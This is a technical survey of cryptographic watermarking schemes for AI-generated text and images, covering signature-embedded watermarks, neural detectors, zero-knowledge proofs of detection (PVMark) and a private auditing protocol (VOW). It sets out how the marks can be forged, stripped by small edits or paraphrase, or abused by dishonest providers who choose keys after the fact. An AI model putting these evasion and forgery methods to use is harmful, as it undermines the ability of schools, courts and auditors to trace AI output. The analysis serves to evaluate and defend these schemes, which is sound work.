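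4. It masks the result with a second hash of the opening block, which makes the bits look random.
5. The model writes a candidate for the next block, and the software hashes it to a single bit. If this matches the next bit of the masked signature, the software keeps the block. Otherwise it discards the block and the model tries again.
6. The software repeats step 5 until it has embedded every bit.

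Steps 2 to 4 amount to

c = H₂(t) ⊕ Encode(Sign(H₁(t)))

Here, t is the opening block, H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, Encode adds the redundant bits, and ⊕ flips a bit wherever the mask has a 1.

Step 5 is called rejection sampling. About half of all candidates match, so each bit takes two attempts on average. The mask protects the quality of the text. If the target bits are random and the hash splits the model's options evenly, each block is as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark.

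Rejection sampling gets stuck on predictable text. If "Rex" is almost certain to follow "Tyrannosaurus" but hashes to the wrong bit, trying again will probably produce "Rex" again. After a set number of attempts, the software keeps the best candidate and leaves the wrong bit for the detector to correct. In the experiments, allowing for two such errors lengthened the embedded string from 328 to 360 bits.

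### An example with four bits

Suppose a signature had only four bits. The model opens an answer with "The Hanseatic League declined because". The software signs the hash of these words and gets 1011. The mask is 0110, so the bits to embed are 1101. In the table, the number after each candidate is its hash.

| Bit to embed | Discarded candidates | Block kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "trade routes shifted" (0) | "new states grew" (1) |
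| 1 | None | "stronger, and their" (1) |
| 0 | "rulers imposed" (1), "fleets displaced" (1) | "own merchants" (0) |
| 1 | None | "took over its trade" (1) |

A teacher with the public key hashes the four blocks and gets 1101. She computes the mask from the opening words, removes it to recover 1011, and checks that this is a valid signature on the opening's hash. If she does not know where the signature starts, she can run the detector at every position.

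If a student changes "own merchants" to "local merchants", the third bit may flip, and so may the fourth, because each hash also covers the blocks before it. The check fails unless both bits stay the same, which has a one-in-four chance.

An unrelated text would pass this four-bit check one time in 16. With 328 bits, the chance at each starting position is less than one in 10⁹⁸. The detector has no threshold, so a provider cannot lower one to get a positive result.

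### What the proofs cover

Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody without the private key can feasibly produce text that passes verification, unless the text shares at least one full block with genuine output. They assume that the signature scheme is secure and treat the hash functions as perfectly random, a standard idealisation in cryptography.

They also prove that nobody without the public key can feasibly tell marked text from unmarked text. The proof requires every block to involve enough choice that no possible block has a probability above 2^−α. The chance that a block hashes to 1 then differs from a half by less than ½√α × 2^(−α/2), except with probability at most 2 × 2^(−α). If α is 8, the chance could be up to 9 percentage points away from 50 per cent, and further away in as many as one block in 128. The guarantee is much weaker for short blocks because they contain less choice.

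Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models*, object that anyone with the public key can tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. This hardly matters to a user who only wants good prose, but it is a problem for one who would rather strangers not know she used a model, because anyone who sees her text can test it.

A more serious limitation is that the signature covers only the opening block. The later blocks carry the signature's bits, but their meaning can change without invalidating it. An attacker who has a genuine marked answer can read the embedded bits with the public key. He can then keep the opening block, write a different continuation, and try alternative wordings of each block until it hashes to the right bit. The provider's own software embeds the bits in the same way, and 328 bits take about 650 attempts. The new text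 verifies even though the marked model wrote only the opening block. Blocks in the experiments were 16 or 32 characters long.

Fairoze and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which someone replaces individual blocks. They defend against it by making each hash depend on the earlier blocks. This prevents isolated replacements, but not an attack that rewrites everything after the opening in order. They write that a forgery must contain "an overwhelming portion of tokens from genuine watermarked text", but their theorem requires an overlap of only one block. A longer opening would protect more text, but a signature of this kind cannot cover the words that carry it.

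### What a dishonest provider could still do

The proofs cover only attackers who lack the private key, so they do not cover the provider. Still, anyone with the public key can run the test without contacting the provider, which can therefore neither refuse to run it nor read the text being tested. Two people who use the same public key on the same text will get the same answer. They need a dated public record of the key, because otherwise the provider could give them different keys or disown an old one.

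The provider also cannot make an existing human essay verify under a key it has already published. The essay's wording fixes the bits that the verifier reads, and these would match a valid signature only by chance. Asking the model to repeat the essay would not help, because copying leaves almost no choice of words in which to embed a signature.

The provider might have more success if it could choose the key after seeing the essay. With ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, anyone can take almost any message and candidate signature and compute a public key that makes the signature valid. A provider using ECDSA could do this with the bits it reads from a long enough essay, then claim that the resulting key had always been its own. Fairoze and colleagues use BLS signatures, for which no such shortcut is known. With either scheme, the attack fails if the key was published before the essay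 existed.

Nothing stops the provider from generating a new marked essay and telling a school that Daniel produced it. The essay would pass anyone's check, but the signature contains no name, account or date, so the result is evidence against Daniel only if he handed in that exact text.

The provider cannot remove a valid signature, but it can dispute what the signature proves. If a libellous article passes verification, the provider could say that someone took the opening of a harmless answer and wrote the rest. Because that attack is easy, a court could not dismiss the explanation based on the signature alone. The provider could also claim that someone had stolen its private key, and could even leak the key to make the claim plausible.

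A malicious provider can still leave outputs unmarked, since Fairoze and colleagues specify only that an honest provider will mark them. However, an auditor can use the public key to look for omissions without relying on the provider's detector. She generates long answers through ordinary accounts and tests them herself, so the provider never learns which texts she tested. It could still treat her accounts differently from other customers'.

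### Length, quality and small edits

In Fairoze and colleagues' experiments, one signature took up about 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16 characters and about 2,000 with blocks of 32. The software kept the model generating until it had embedded the whole signature. The EU's Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so this scheme alone would leave many chat answers without the required watermark.

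To measure quality, Fairoze and colleagues generated 250 texts per setting with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 Turbo score them from 0 to 100. The average scores for marked and unmarked text all fell between 27 and 40, and no method was clearly better than the others. But the scores varied widely and even unmarked text scored low, so this test could easily miss a moderate loss of quality.

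Luan and colleagues later tested the scheme on Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, with very different results. The detector found the mark in 97.4 per cent of 1,000-token texts, but the marked output was close to unusable.

| Measure | Unmarked text | Marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower means more fluent) | 5.10 | 1,885.12 |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 81.12% | 1.36% |
| Programming tasks solved (HumanEval) | 54.88% | 0% |
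| Time per token | 25 ms | 181 ms |

One of Luan and colleagues' samples, meant to continue a news story about software, contains the words "Primary Microsoft will manager to". They designed a competing scheme, VOW, so they had an interest in the outcome. The maths and programming tests also require short, exact answers, whereas Fairoze and colleagues recommend their scheme only for long texts. That difference does not explain the garbled news story, since the samples from Mistral 7B read like ordinary news copy. Differences in model or settings may account for some of the gap.

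The two groups agree that the mark is easy to remove. Luan and colleagues found that detection failed after they replaced 30 per cent of eligible words with synonyms, and after a model paraphrased the text. Far smaller edits should be enough to defeat detection. Each hash covers the earlier blocks, so changing one word near the start of a signature flips about half of the bits after it. The error correction in the experiments allowed for two errors. The proof guarantees detection only if a passage twice as long as a complete signature block survives intact, which here means about 2,000 consecutive tokens. A student could usually defeat the detector by changing one well-placed word in every thousand tokens.

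### Signing a fingerprint of an image

One remedy would be to sign something that stays the same when people edit the content. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to images. A neural network condenses the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should barely change when someone crops or compresses the image. The provider signs the embedding, then hides both the embedding and the signature in the image with an ordinary watermark. The detector checks the signature and compares the signed embedding with the embedding of the image it received.

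They prove that this would work if nobody could make two visibly different images with matching embeddings. None of the networks they tested met this condition. Because the detector is public, an attacker can study the network and adjust an image until it has the embedding he wants.

AUC measures the damage. It is the probability that a network rates a matching pair of images as more similar than a mismatched pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The best version of a network called SSCD scored 0.986 on unaltered images. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255, the score fell to 0.057, so the network was nearly always wrong. DINOv2, another leading network, resisted the attack better but was still vulnerable.

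The watermark's limited capacity is a lesser problem. TrustMark, a public image watermark, holds about 200 bits, while even a compact signature takes 384 bits at the usual level of security. The researchers expect engineering improvements to close this gap. Fairoze's 2026 dissertation, *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, concludes that current machine learning cannot produce the robust embedding networks the scheme needs.

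### Releasing a neural detector

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents UPV, which uses two neural networks instead of a signature. The provider keeps the first network secret and uses it to decide which tokens are green. The provider publishes the second, which classifies a whole text as watermarked or not. The requester can run this second network privately, and 200 tokens are enough for detection.

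In Liu and colleagues' tests, the public network wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 1.2 per cent of unmarked texts, depending on the model and the data, and missed between 0.4 and 4.7 per cent of marked ones. When Luan and colleagues ran the network on a million unmarked texts, it flagged 1,748, or about 0.17 per cent. At that rate, a school system that submits 10,000 human essays should expect about 17 false positives. Unlike with the binomial test, the provider cannot choose the network's false-positive rate in advance.

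The evidence for unforgeability is experimental. Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the secret network from the public network's outputs and from word frequencies, and had little success unless the secret network processed very few tokens at a time. Publishing the detector lets an attacker keep editing text until it tests negative, but their analysis of evasion excludes this attack by assuming that the attacker has no access to the detector.

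A provider cannot lie about the public network's output, since anyone can rerun the network. But the provider trains that network, and could train it to flag a particular essay the provider has already seen. Luan and colleagues also point out that nothing cryptographically ties the public network to the secret network that marks the text. They compared the public network's output with a count of the tokens that the secret network classifies as green. Of the million unmarked texts, the count flagged 7,920, and the public network flagged only 1,437 of those.

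### Giving the test to chosen detectors

Huang and colleagues think letting everyone test a text for a watermark can harm users' privacy and providers' commercial interests. In their scheme, the provider watermarks a text for a chosen group, such as a court, an exam board and a newspaper. Each member has its own secret key and can run the test without the provider. The construction resembles that of Fairoze and colleagues but uses a type of signature that only group members can check.

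Its consistency guarantee means that members whose keys are secure get the same answer about any text, even one designed to make their results differ. A provider therefore cannot mark a text so that the court gets a positive result and the newspaper a negative one. An accused student outside the group still cannot run the test.

The group also cannot prove its result to her. The scheme lets the members jointly fabricate texts that outsiders cannot distinguish from marked ones. Huang and colleagues include this property so that users can deny having used the model, even if members' keys leak. It also makes a positive result poor evidence in a public dispute, because the members could have produced the text themselves. An optional extension lets the provider prove publicly that it generated a text, but the provider decides when to do so, so the absence of a proof does not show that the text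 came from elsewhere.

### Testing without any key

The schemes from Fairoze et al., Liu et al. and Huang et al. require the provider to adopt a new watermark. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) proposes TTP-Detect, which is meant to work with existing watermarks. An accredited auditor tests the text without the watermarking key, but the provider must give the auditor access to its model and the ability to turn the watermark on and off.

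The auditor first collects marked and unmarked continuations of 6,000 passages and trains a small language model to tell them apart. When a disputed text arrives, she prompts the provider's model with its first 50 tokens and collects 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. She then measures which group the disputed text resembles more, both in the small model's internal representation and in how predictable its words are.

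This works well for watermarks that noticeably change the model's word choices. For the green-red watermark, the AUC (here, the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one) was between 0.993 and 0.999. For Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, it was between 0.896 and 0.957. At the thresholds Wang and colleagues report, the test caught between 86 and 91 per cent of SynthID texts but wrongly flagged between 7 and 21.5 per cent of unmarked ones, and even 7 per cent is far too high for accusing a student. A stricter threshold would flag fewer unmarked texts but miss more marked ones.

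TTP-Detect, whose name refers to a "trusted third party", also depends on the provider's honesty, because the auditor learns what marked text looks like only from samples the provider supplies. A provider that wanted to deny generating a text could leave the watermark out of the samples it labels as marked, or use a different key for them. The provider would also learn from the 50-token prompt which text was in dispute, so it could answer routine tests honestly and cheat only in that case. The requester must show the auditor the whole text and trust a test that the auditor keeps secret.

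## Proving a watermark test without revealing the key: PVMark

A provider can use an ordinary watermark, keep its key secret, run the test itself, and attach a proof that it ran the test correctly. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) shows how to do this for three text watermarks, including the green-red scheme and SynthID-Text. Outsiders cannot run the test themselves, as they could with a public-key watermark, but they can check the result. *DHMark* (2026), a later public-key design, describes PVMark as a private-key detector that the public can audit.

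Duan and colleagues start from a lawsuit in which a company claims that a text carries its model's watermark and the court asks for evidence. If the company hands over its key, someone may leak it, and others could then remove the mark or, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes, forge it. If the company keeps the key secret, the court has only the company's word. A student accused based on a provider's signed result likewise has only the provider's word.

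### What the provider proves

For the green-red watermark, the procedure is as follows:

1. Before using the key, the provider publishes a commitment to it, in practice a hash.
2. To test a text, the provider's software hashes the key with the token before each position. This gives a seed.
3. It hashes the seed with the token that actually appears. The result is a random-looking number between 0 and a very large prime.
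4. If the number is below a fixed fraction of that prime, the token is green. The experiments used a quarter.
5. The software counts the green tokens.
6. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out steps 2 to 5 correctly with a key it does not reveal.
7. Anyone can check the proof, calculate the score from the count and compare the score with the declared detection threshold.

In symbols, the proof covers

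sᵢ = H(k, xᵢ₋₁), rᵢ = H(sᵢ, xᵢ), g = the number of positions where rᵢ < γp

Here k is the key, xᵢ is the token at position i, sᵢ is the seed, γ is the green share and p is the prime. The proof does not need to cover step 7, because the checker can do that arithmetic herself.

As a small example, suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, so a token is green if its number is below 25. The text is "own merchants took over its trade".

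| Previous word and word tested | Number | Green? |
|---|---|---|
| own merchants | 12 | Yes |
| merchants took | 81 | No |
| took over | 7 | Yes |
| over its | 40 | No |
| its trade | 19 | Yes |

The provider reveals the text, the cut-off of 25, the count of 3 and the proof. It keeps the key and the last two columns of the table secret. A school, a student and a court can check the same proof, and each learns that three of the five words are green but not which three.

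The proof must also be tied to the commitment from step 1. PVMark's security analysis relies on this commitment, but its printed algorithm omits it from the public inputs. A proof that followed the algorithm as printed would show only that some key gives this count. An implementation must therefore also prove that the secret key hashes to the published commitment, which adds one hash to the 200 or 400 already required for a 200-token text.

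### Changes to the watermark

The original green-red scheme shuffles the whole vocabulary at each step, which takes a lot of computation to prove. PVMark colours each token separately, so the green share of the vocabulary is a quarter only on average. This also removes one objection to the binomial test, which assumes that the scheme colours tokens independently.

Common hash functions such as SHA-256 were unsuitable because their outputs do not spread evenly over the range of numbers that the proof systems use. Three functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs (MiMC, Poseidon and Poseidon2) passed a test of evenness in about 99 per cent of trials. Duan and colleagues report that detection, text quality and robustness stayed almost the same after these changes. But the provider has to generate text with the altered watermark, so it cannot use PVMark on text it has already marked with the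 standard version.

PVMark does not stop repeated word pairs from inflating the green-token count. The checker can see the repetitions but not their colours. To be safe, she could subtract one from the count for each repeat, or the provider could prove a count of distinct pairs.

### How long the proofs take

Duan and colleagues tried four proof systems: Groth16, PlonK, halo2 and Nova. Nova was the fastest for texts of 200 tokens or more. It divides the text into blocks and merges the claims about them into one, so the provider does not have to prove each block separately. Nova would normally disclose the running count of green tokens after every block, which would show where they are. PVMark discloses only a hash of the count combined with a secret number.

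The third watermark tested, Segment-Watermark, embeds a message such as the owner's identity. The table gives approximate setup and proving times with Nova on a server with 256 GB of memory.

| Watermark | 200 tokens | About 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green-red | 16 seconds | 30 seconds |
| SynthID-Text | 32 seconds | 175 seconds |
| Segment-Watermark | Not given | 75 seconds |

SynthID-Text takes longer because the software must compute 30 values for every token. For a 200-token text with the green-red watermark, the proof was 0.8 kilobytes with Groth16, 2.3 with PlonK, about 10 with Nova and 14 with halo2. Checking a proof never took more than two seconds.

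At 32 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 short essays would take one such server almost four days. A provider could save most of that time by producing proofs only for disputed results.

Groth16 produces the smallest proofs, but it needs a trusted party to run a setup procedure for each new computation, as Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign*. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs, so the provider should not run it alone.

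### Choosing the key after seeing the text

A valid proof is weak evidence if the provider could choose its key after seeing the text. Suppose a human-written essay has 200 scored tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. On average, 50 tokens would be green by chance, and a threshold of 78 gives a false-positive rate of just under 1 in 100,000. A provider that has not committed to a key can try random keys until one makes at least 78 of the essay's tokens green.

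If each key succeeds with probability p = 1/100,000, the provider needs 1/p, or 100,000, tries on average. Its chance of success within N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The chance of finding a key that gives the essay at least 78 green tokens is 63 per cent after 100,000 tries and 95 per cent after 300,000. With one hash per token, 100,000 tries take 20 million hashes, which an ordinary computer can manage. The provider then publishes a commitment to the successful key and generates the proof in another 16 seconds. The proof is valid because the essay does have at least 78 green tokens under that key.

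False denial is even easier. If a model wrote the essay, almost any key other than the one used to mark it will give a negative result, so the provider's first random choice will nearly always work. Duan and colleagues discuss only this attack, which they call the only viable one. They rely on the commitment to prevent it. If the provider publishes the commitment early enough, this also prevents the search for an incriminating key.

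Image copyright researchers already knew about such searches. *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* showed how to make counterfeit watermarks, and concluded that anyone could claim any watermarked image unless watermarking procedures were standardised. Some designers responded by requiring each mark to be computed from the original image, the owner's name and a key, using an irreversible function. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003) pointed out in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* that a false claimant could succeed without reversing the function, by trying new inputs until the detector gave a false alarm. They proposed accepting only marks that included a trusted party's signature, so that he could not produce valid candidates by himself.

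A public commitment limits the search without needing a trusted party to issue marks. If the provider publishes a commitment to one key on 1 March and a student writes her essay on 5 March, the provider has one chance in 100,000 of flagging it. The commitment must predate the essay, not just the dispute, and the student needs a dated copy that the provider cannot change.

### Why the number of keys matters

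An early commitment gives little protection if the provider commits to many keys and later picks one. With 100,000 keys, the chance that at least one flags a given human essay is again 63 per cent. A single published hash does not show that the provider has only one key, because the provider could put all 100,000 in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. The public record has to list one key for each model and period, and the proof has to use that key.

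Honest providers may also have several keys. A provider that changes its key every month will have used 60 after five years. If nobody knows when a text was generated, the provider may have to test all 60, which raises the chance of at least one false positive from 1 in 100,000 to about 60 in 100,000. To keep the overall rate at 1 in 100,000, it would need a stricter threshold that gives each test a false-positive rate of about 1 in 6 million. To deny that its model wrote the text, the provider would have to prove a negative result for every key that might have been in use, because otherwise it could test a key from the wrong month.

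The choice of passage creates the same problem. A 2,000-token essay contains 1,801 passages of 200 consecutive tokens. If the provider can test all of them and report only the highest score, its chance of finding a false positive could be as high as 1.8 per cent. The provider should therefore publish its rule for choosing passages, its method for dividing text into tokens and its detection threshold along with the commitment.

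### Which offences remain possible

The table assumes that the provider fixed one key and a complete test in advance, and that the proof refers to that key.

| Offence | Effect of PVMark |
|---|---|
| False accusation | Prevents a false count; chance errors remain at the declared rate |
| False denial | Prevents it for text that the provider marked with the committed key |
| Refusal | None; the provider can decline to run the test or produce a proof |
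| Inconsistent answers | Prevents them, because a text has only one count under one key |
| Silent omission | None; the proof covers detection, not generation |
| Reading submitted texts | None; both the provider and the checker see the text |
| Evasion | None; paraphrasing still weakens the watermark |
| Forgery | None; a forged text receives a valid proof |
| Probing | May make it easier, because the provider discloses the exact count |

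A provider could also commit to one key and mark its output with another. Every proof would be valid, but the tests would find no more green tokens than chance predicts. A user could expose this by generating several long texts and asking for proofs. If the provider had signed the conversations, as it does under VCT, it could not deny having generated the texts. However, the provider could still refuse to produce the proofs.

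Unlike the protocol of Luan and colleagues, PVMark gives the requester no privacy. As they point out, the tested text is a public input to the proof. A newspaper that wanted others to verify the result for a leaked document would have to show the document to the provider and to everyone who checked the proof.

A valid proof also does not show how the text came to have so many green tokens. Someone suspected of stealing a company's model could have obtained the text as an ordinary customer, so Duan and colleagues go too far when they say that a verified watermark confirms that the suspect illegally possesses the model.

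The exact count also helps a user learn the watermark. Suppose a user submits a text, replaces the last token with another and submits it again. If the count rises by one, the old token was red and the new one is green in that position. A service that gave only a positive or negative answer would reveal this less often.

### Earlier proofs for images

Image watermarking researchers recognised this risk more than twenty years ago. Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001), in *Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection and Proof of Ownership*, designed a protocol for showing that a score exceeds the threshold without revealing the score. They used a well-known watermark that makes small changes to an image's frequency components. The detector multiplies each component by the matching number in the secret mark and adds the results.

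The owner publishes commitments to the numbers in the mark. Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, so the checker can use the image to compute a commitment to the total without learning the mark. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that the total is high enough. With a different final step, the owner can prove that the mark is absent.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi note that disclosing the final value would be faster, but repeated disclosures would make attacks possible. PVMark discloses its final value, a count. A provider could keep the count secret by also proving the comparison with the detection threshold in zero knowledge and disclosing only the result.

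In their scheme for proving ownership, a registration centre draws the mark at random and signs a certificate containing the commitments and the threshold. This prevents the owner from searching for a convenient mark, but everybody has to trust the centre. An AI provider could similarly let an independent body contribute randomness to its key.

*First Summary Report on Asymmetric Watermarking* (Adelsbach, Barni and colleagues, 2005) credits Gopalakrishnan and colleagues with the idea of wrapping a cryptographic proof around a standard detector. Some early versions leaked information. One hid the real mark in a published list of fakes, and the owner proved that at least one mark on the list was real. *Cryptography Meets Watermarking* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Sadeghi) explains that an attacker could remove the marks one at a time until the owner's proof failed, which would take only half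 the list on average.

### Proofs for neural detectors

Some newer watermarks use a neural network as their detector, so the provider has to prove that it ran the whole network correctly. *Provable Watermark Extraction* (Bagad, Domb and colleagues) did this for Stable Signature, Meta's watermark for AI-generated images. The proof took 5.4 minutes for an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

The network's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) have to stay secret, like a watermarking key. Bagad and colleagues require the provider to publish a commitment to the weights along with the watermarking system. A commitment is even more important here, because a provider that could choose the weights later could train a network to find the mark in one particular image instead of guessing at random.

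RoSeMary, Zhang and colleagues' system for computer code, embeds a secret signature by renaming variables and rearranging statements. The owner proves that a secret network recovers the signature from the code with few enough errors. The 18.75-kilobyte proof took 6.79 seconds to produce and about 120 milliseconds to check.

That proof was for a signature of only four bits, which a random signature matches one time in 16. In the experiments, the detector wrongly flagged 5 to 6 per cent of unmarked code. The printed algorithm also lists no commitment to the signature or the network. Without one, a dishonest owner could run the network on somebody else's code and claim whatever four bits came out as the signature.

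The proof also starts from a list of numbers representing the code, not the code itself. The owner produces this list beforehand with another network. Unless the checker can also run that network, she has to trust the owner's claim that the numbers represent the disputed code.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware could also run a test without revealing the key. *DataSafe* (2024), a copyright system that does not cover AI-generated text, embeds and extracts the watermark inside an authenticated device, so the person checking the mark never receives the secret that shows where it is.

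A text provider could similarly put its key and detector in a protected processor that signs each result. This would probably be much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone would have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody could extract the key or tamper with the program. The provider would still have to commit to the key in advance. Otherwise, it could find a key that flags a student's essay and load it into the processor.

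## Private queries with checkable answers: VOW

PVMark lets a school check a provider's count, but the provider and everyone who checks the proof must see the essay. VOW, a protocol by Luan and colleagues, hides the text from the detection service and still gives the requester an answer she can check. They published it in April 2026 and have since revised it. The revision adds a way to show a result to other people and drops the claim that users could not forge the watermark. This section describes the revised version except where it names the April one.

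### Auditing text the requester already holds

Suppose a company wants to know which passages in its internal documents came from a particular provider's model. It does not want to send the documents to an AI company, especially one it may later accuse of wrongdoing. Nobody has edited the text to disguise its origin, so resistance to editing matters less than it would in a school, while privacy and a checkable answer matter more.

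Luan and colleagues treat the detection service as malicious. It may send any reply it likes, and it may try to learn the text. They set three goals:

- **Input privacy:** the service learns nothing about the text beyond its approximate length.
- **Detection soundness:** if the requester accepts a result, it is the result that the declared test gives for her text under the committed key, except with negligible probability.
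- **Transferable evidence:** another person can later confirm the result without the key or the provider's help.

All three goals concern detection. None of them obliges the provider to mark its output.

### How the test works

VOW uses a green-red watermark and, like PVMark, colours each token separately. A keyed function turns a token and its context (by default, the two preceding tokens) into a number between 0 and 1, and the token is green if the number is below a half. In "own merchants took", the context for "took" is "own merchants".

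The function is a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function, or VOPRF. The requester supplies the input, the service supplies the key, and only the requester learns the output. VOW uses the version specified by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, in *RFC 9497*, a document from a research group that works on cryptography for the internet. A test goes as follows:

1. The requester downloads a signed setup record, which contains the public key and the rules of the test.
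2. She divides her text into context-token pairs and removes duplicates, so that a repeated phrase cannot inflate the count.
3. She blinds each pair, i.e. disguises it with a fresh random number, and sends the whole batch to the service.
4. The service applies its secret key to every blinded pair. It returns the results with one proof that it used the key that matches the public key.
5. She checks the proof and removes the blinding, which gives her the colour of each token.
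6. She counts the green tokens, runs the exact binomial test and applies the threshold from the setup record.

The requester does the counting, so the service never learns whether the result was positive. The service therefore cannot selectively withhold embarrassing results.

The blinding depends on the fact that powers can be applied in any order:

((H₁(x)ʳ)ˢ)^(1/r) = H₁(x)ˢ

Here x is the pair, H₁ is a hash function that turns x into an element of a mathematical group, r is the requester's random number and s is the secret key. A final hash of x and H₁(x)ˢ gives the number that determines the colour.

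Real groups are very large, but the calculation also works with small numbers. Suppose we take the remainder after dividing every result by 23, and the secret key is 7. The public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash "own merchants" and "took" | Requester | H₁(x) | 3 |
| Blind with r = 4 | Requester | 3⁴ | 12 |
| Apply the secret key | Service | 12⁷ | 16 |
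| Remove the blinding | Requester | 16³ | 2 |

Cubing undoes the fourth power because exponents in this group wrap around at 11, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11. The requester hashes the pair together with 2. If the hash is 0.31, "took" is green. When the provider's software marked the text, it calculated 3⁷ directly and also got 2, so both sides agree on the colour.

The service receives only the 12. A pair that hashed to 8 would also have become 12 if the requester had drawn r = 7, so the service cannot tell the two pairs apart, however much computing power it has. Luan and colleagues prove that, for two texts of n pairs each, the distributions of what the service receives are within a statistical distance of 2n/q, where q is the size of the group. For 200 pairs and a group of about 2²⁵² elements, one of the options in the specification, this bound is less than 1 in 10⁷³.

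The service still sees who is asking, when, and how many pairs they send. If a newspaper submits one long text the day before it publishes a story about the provider, the provider may guess what the text is.

### How the proof works

In the example, the service has to show that the power that turns 12 into 16 is the same one that turns 2 into the public key, 13. It does this without revealing that the power is 7:

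1. The service picks a random number, say 5, and computes 2⁵ = 9 and 12⁵ = 18.
2. It hashes 9 and 18 with the other public values to get a challenge, say 3.
3. It computes 5 − 3 × 7, which is 6 once the exponents wrap around, and sends the requester the 3 and the 6.
4. The requester computes 2⁶ × 13³ = 9 and 12⁶ × 16³ = 18, then confirms that hashing these values gives 3.

If the service had applied a different key to the pair, it could pass only by choosing its values to suit the challenge. It cannot do that because the challenge is a hash of those values.

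One such proof can cover a whole batch. The service raises each blinded pair to a power derived from a hash, multiplies the results together, and does the same with its replies. It then proves the relationship between the two products. A single false reply would almost certainly make the proof fail. The proof is 64 bytes, however long the text.

The theory behind this step is less complete than the rest. Davidson and colleagues state that no security analysis was available for their protocol with batching or with several server keys. The soundness theorem for VOW assumes that batched proofs are sound. A cautious requester could ask for a separate proof of each pair, which would require more data.

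### How a later reviewer rechecks the result

Suppose the company finds that a report it bought from a contractor tests positive, and the contractor disputes this before an arbitrator. The company gives the arbitrator the report, the setup record and a transcript of the audit, which includes the random numbers used for blinding. The arbitrator then makes four checks:

1. The signature on the setup record is valid.
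2. The transcript has exactly one entry for each pair that the text should produce, and each blinded value follows from its pair and random number.
3. The service's proof is valid.
4. Removing the blinding and repeating the count gives the claimed result.

The second check prevents the company from quietly leaving out red tokens. The third prevents it from inventing the service's replies, because the company does not have the key. A signed result under the EU's Code of Practice gives no such assurance.

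The arbitrator has to see the report, so VOW keeps the text private only from the service. Even that protection ends if the transcript becomes public, because the service could then use the random numbers to match the text to a query it had stored.

A failed audit is harder to prove than a successful one. If the proof is invalid, the requester rejects the whole batch and cannot tell which reply was wrong. She also cannot convince an arbitrator that the service was at fault, because anyone can make up an invalid reply. For her complaint to be credible, the service would have to sign its replies.

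### Accuracy, speed and text quality

Luan and colleagues tested VOW on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, using the openings of news articles as prompts. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the test detected 99.4 per cent of marked texts of about 200 tokens. It flagged six of a million unmarked texts, fewer than the ten expected at that rate.

Six is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 in a million. But there is good reason to expect a rate slightly below the nominal 1 in 100,000, because green counts are whole numbers and the threshold can rarely match that rate exactly. With 200 distinct pairs, a text needs 131 green tokens to test positive, which happens by chance about 7 times in a million.

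VOW's computation for a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds, not counting network delays. PVMark needed about 16 seconds to prove a count for 200 tokens, on different hardware. VOW is faster partly because it proves less. PVMark discloses only the total, whereas VOW lets the requester work out each token's colour.

The traffic is about 13.5 times the size of the text, because each pair becomes a large number that travels in both directions. A text of 2.4 kilobytes, or roughly 500 tokens, needs about 32 kilobytes of traffic. Traffic at this ratio would be trivial for one essay and manageable for a large archive.

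To mark text, the provider's software draws a token from the model's usual probabilities and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the software keeps it with probability e^−δ, where δ is the bonus for green tokens, and otherwise draws again. This avoids evaluating the function for all 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary at each step, which would make generation very slow. With the default bonus of 3, the software keeps one red token in 20 and needs about 1.9 draws per token. The resulting probabilities exactly match those of an ordinary green-red watermark. In the April version's tests, with a bonus of 2.5, marking raised the time per token from 25 to 31 milliseconds when the model was serving one request.

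The April version also measured the effect on tasks with little freedom of wording. The table compares VOW with LeftHash, a common form of the green-red watermark.

| Output | School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | Programming tasks solved (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 81.1% | 54.9% |
| VOW, bonus of 2 | 77.9% | 53.7% |
| VOW, bonus of 2.5 | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| LeftHash | 75.6% | 45.7% |

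HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the drop from 54.9 to 50 per cent amounts to eight tasks. The maths benchmark is larger, and its loss of five percentage points is a real decline in quality. These settings also used four tokens of context, not two. A larger bonus generally lowers quality, so the revised version's default of 3 may lower it further. Luan and colleagues offer 2.5 as an alternative for providers that care more about quality.

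### What a dishonest provider can still do

For the reasons given for PVMark's key, the table assumes that everyone uses the same setup record and that this record predates the disputed text.

| Offence | What VOW changes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation | The requester will not accept a false count | Chance errors at the declared rate |
| False denial | The requester will not accept a false count | Marking text with an undeclared key |
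| Refusal | The service cannot base it on the text or the result | Refusing a particular requester, or sending invalid proofs |
| Inconsistent answers | A text has one result under one setup record | Showing people different setup records, if nobody compares them |
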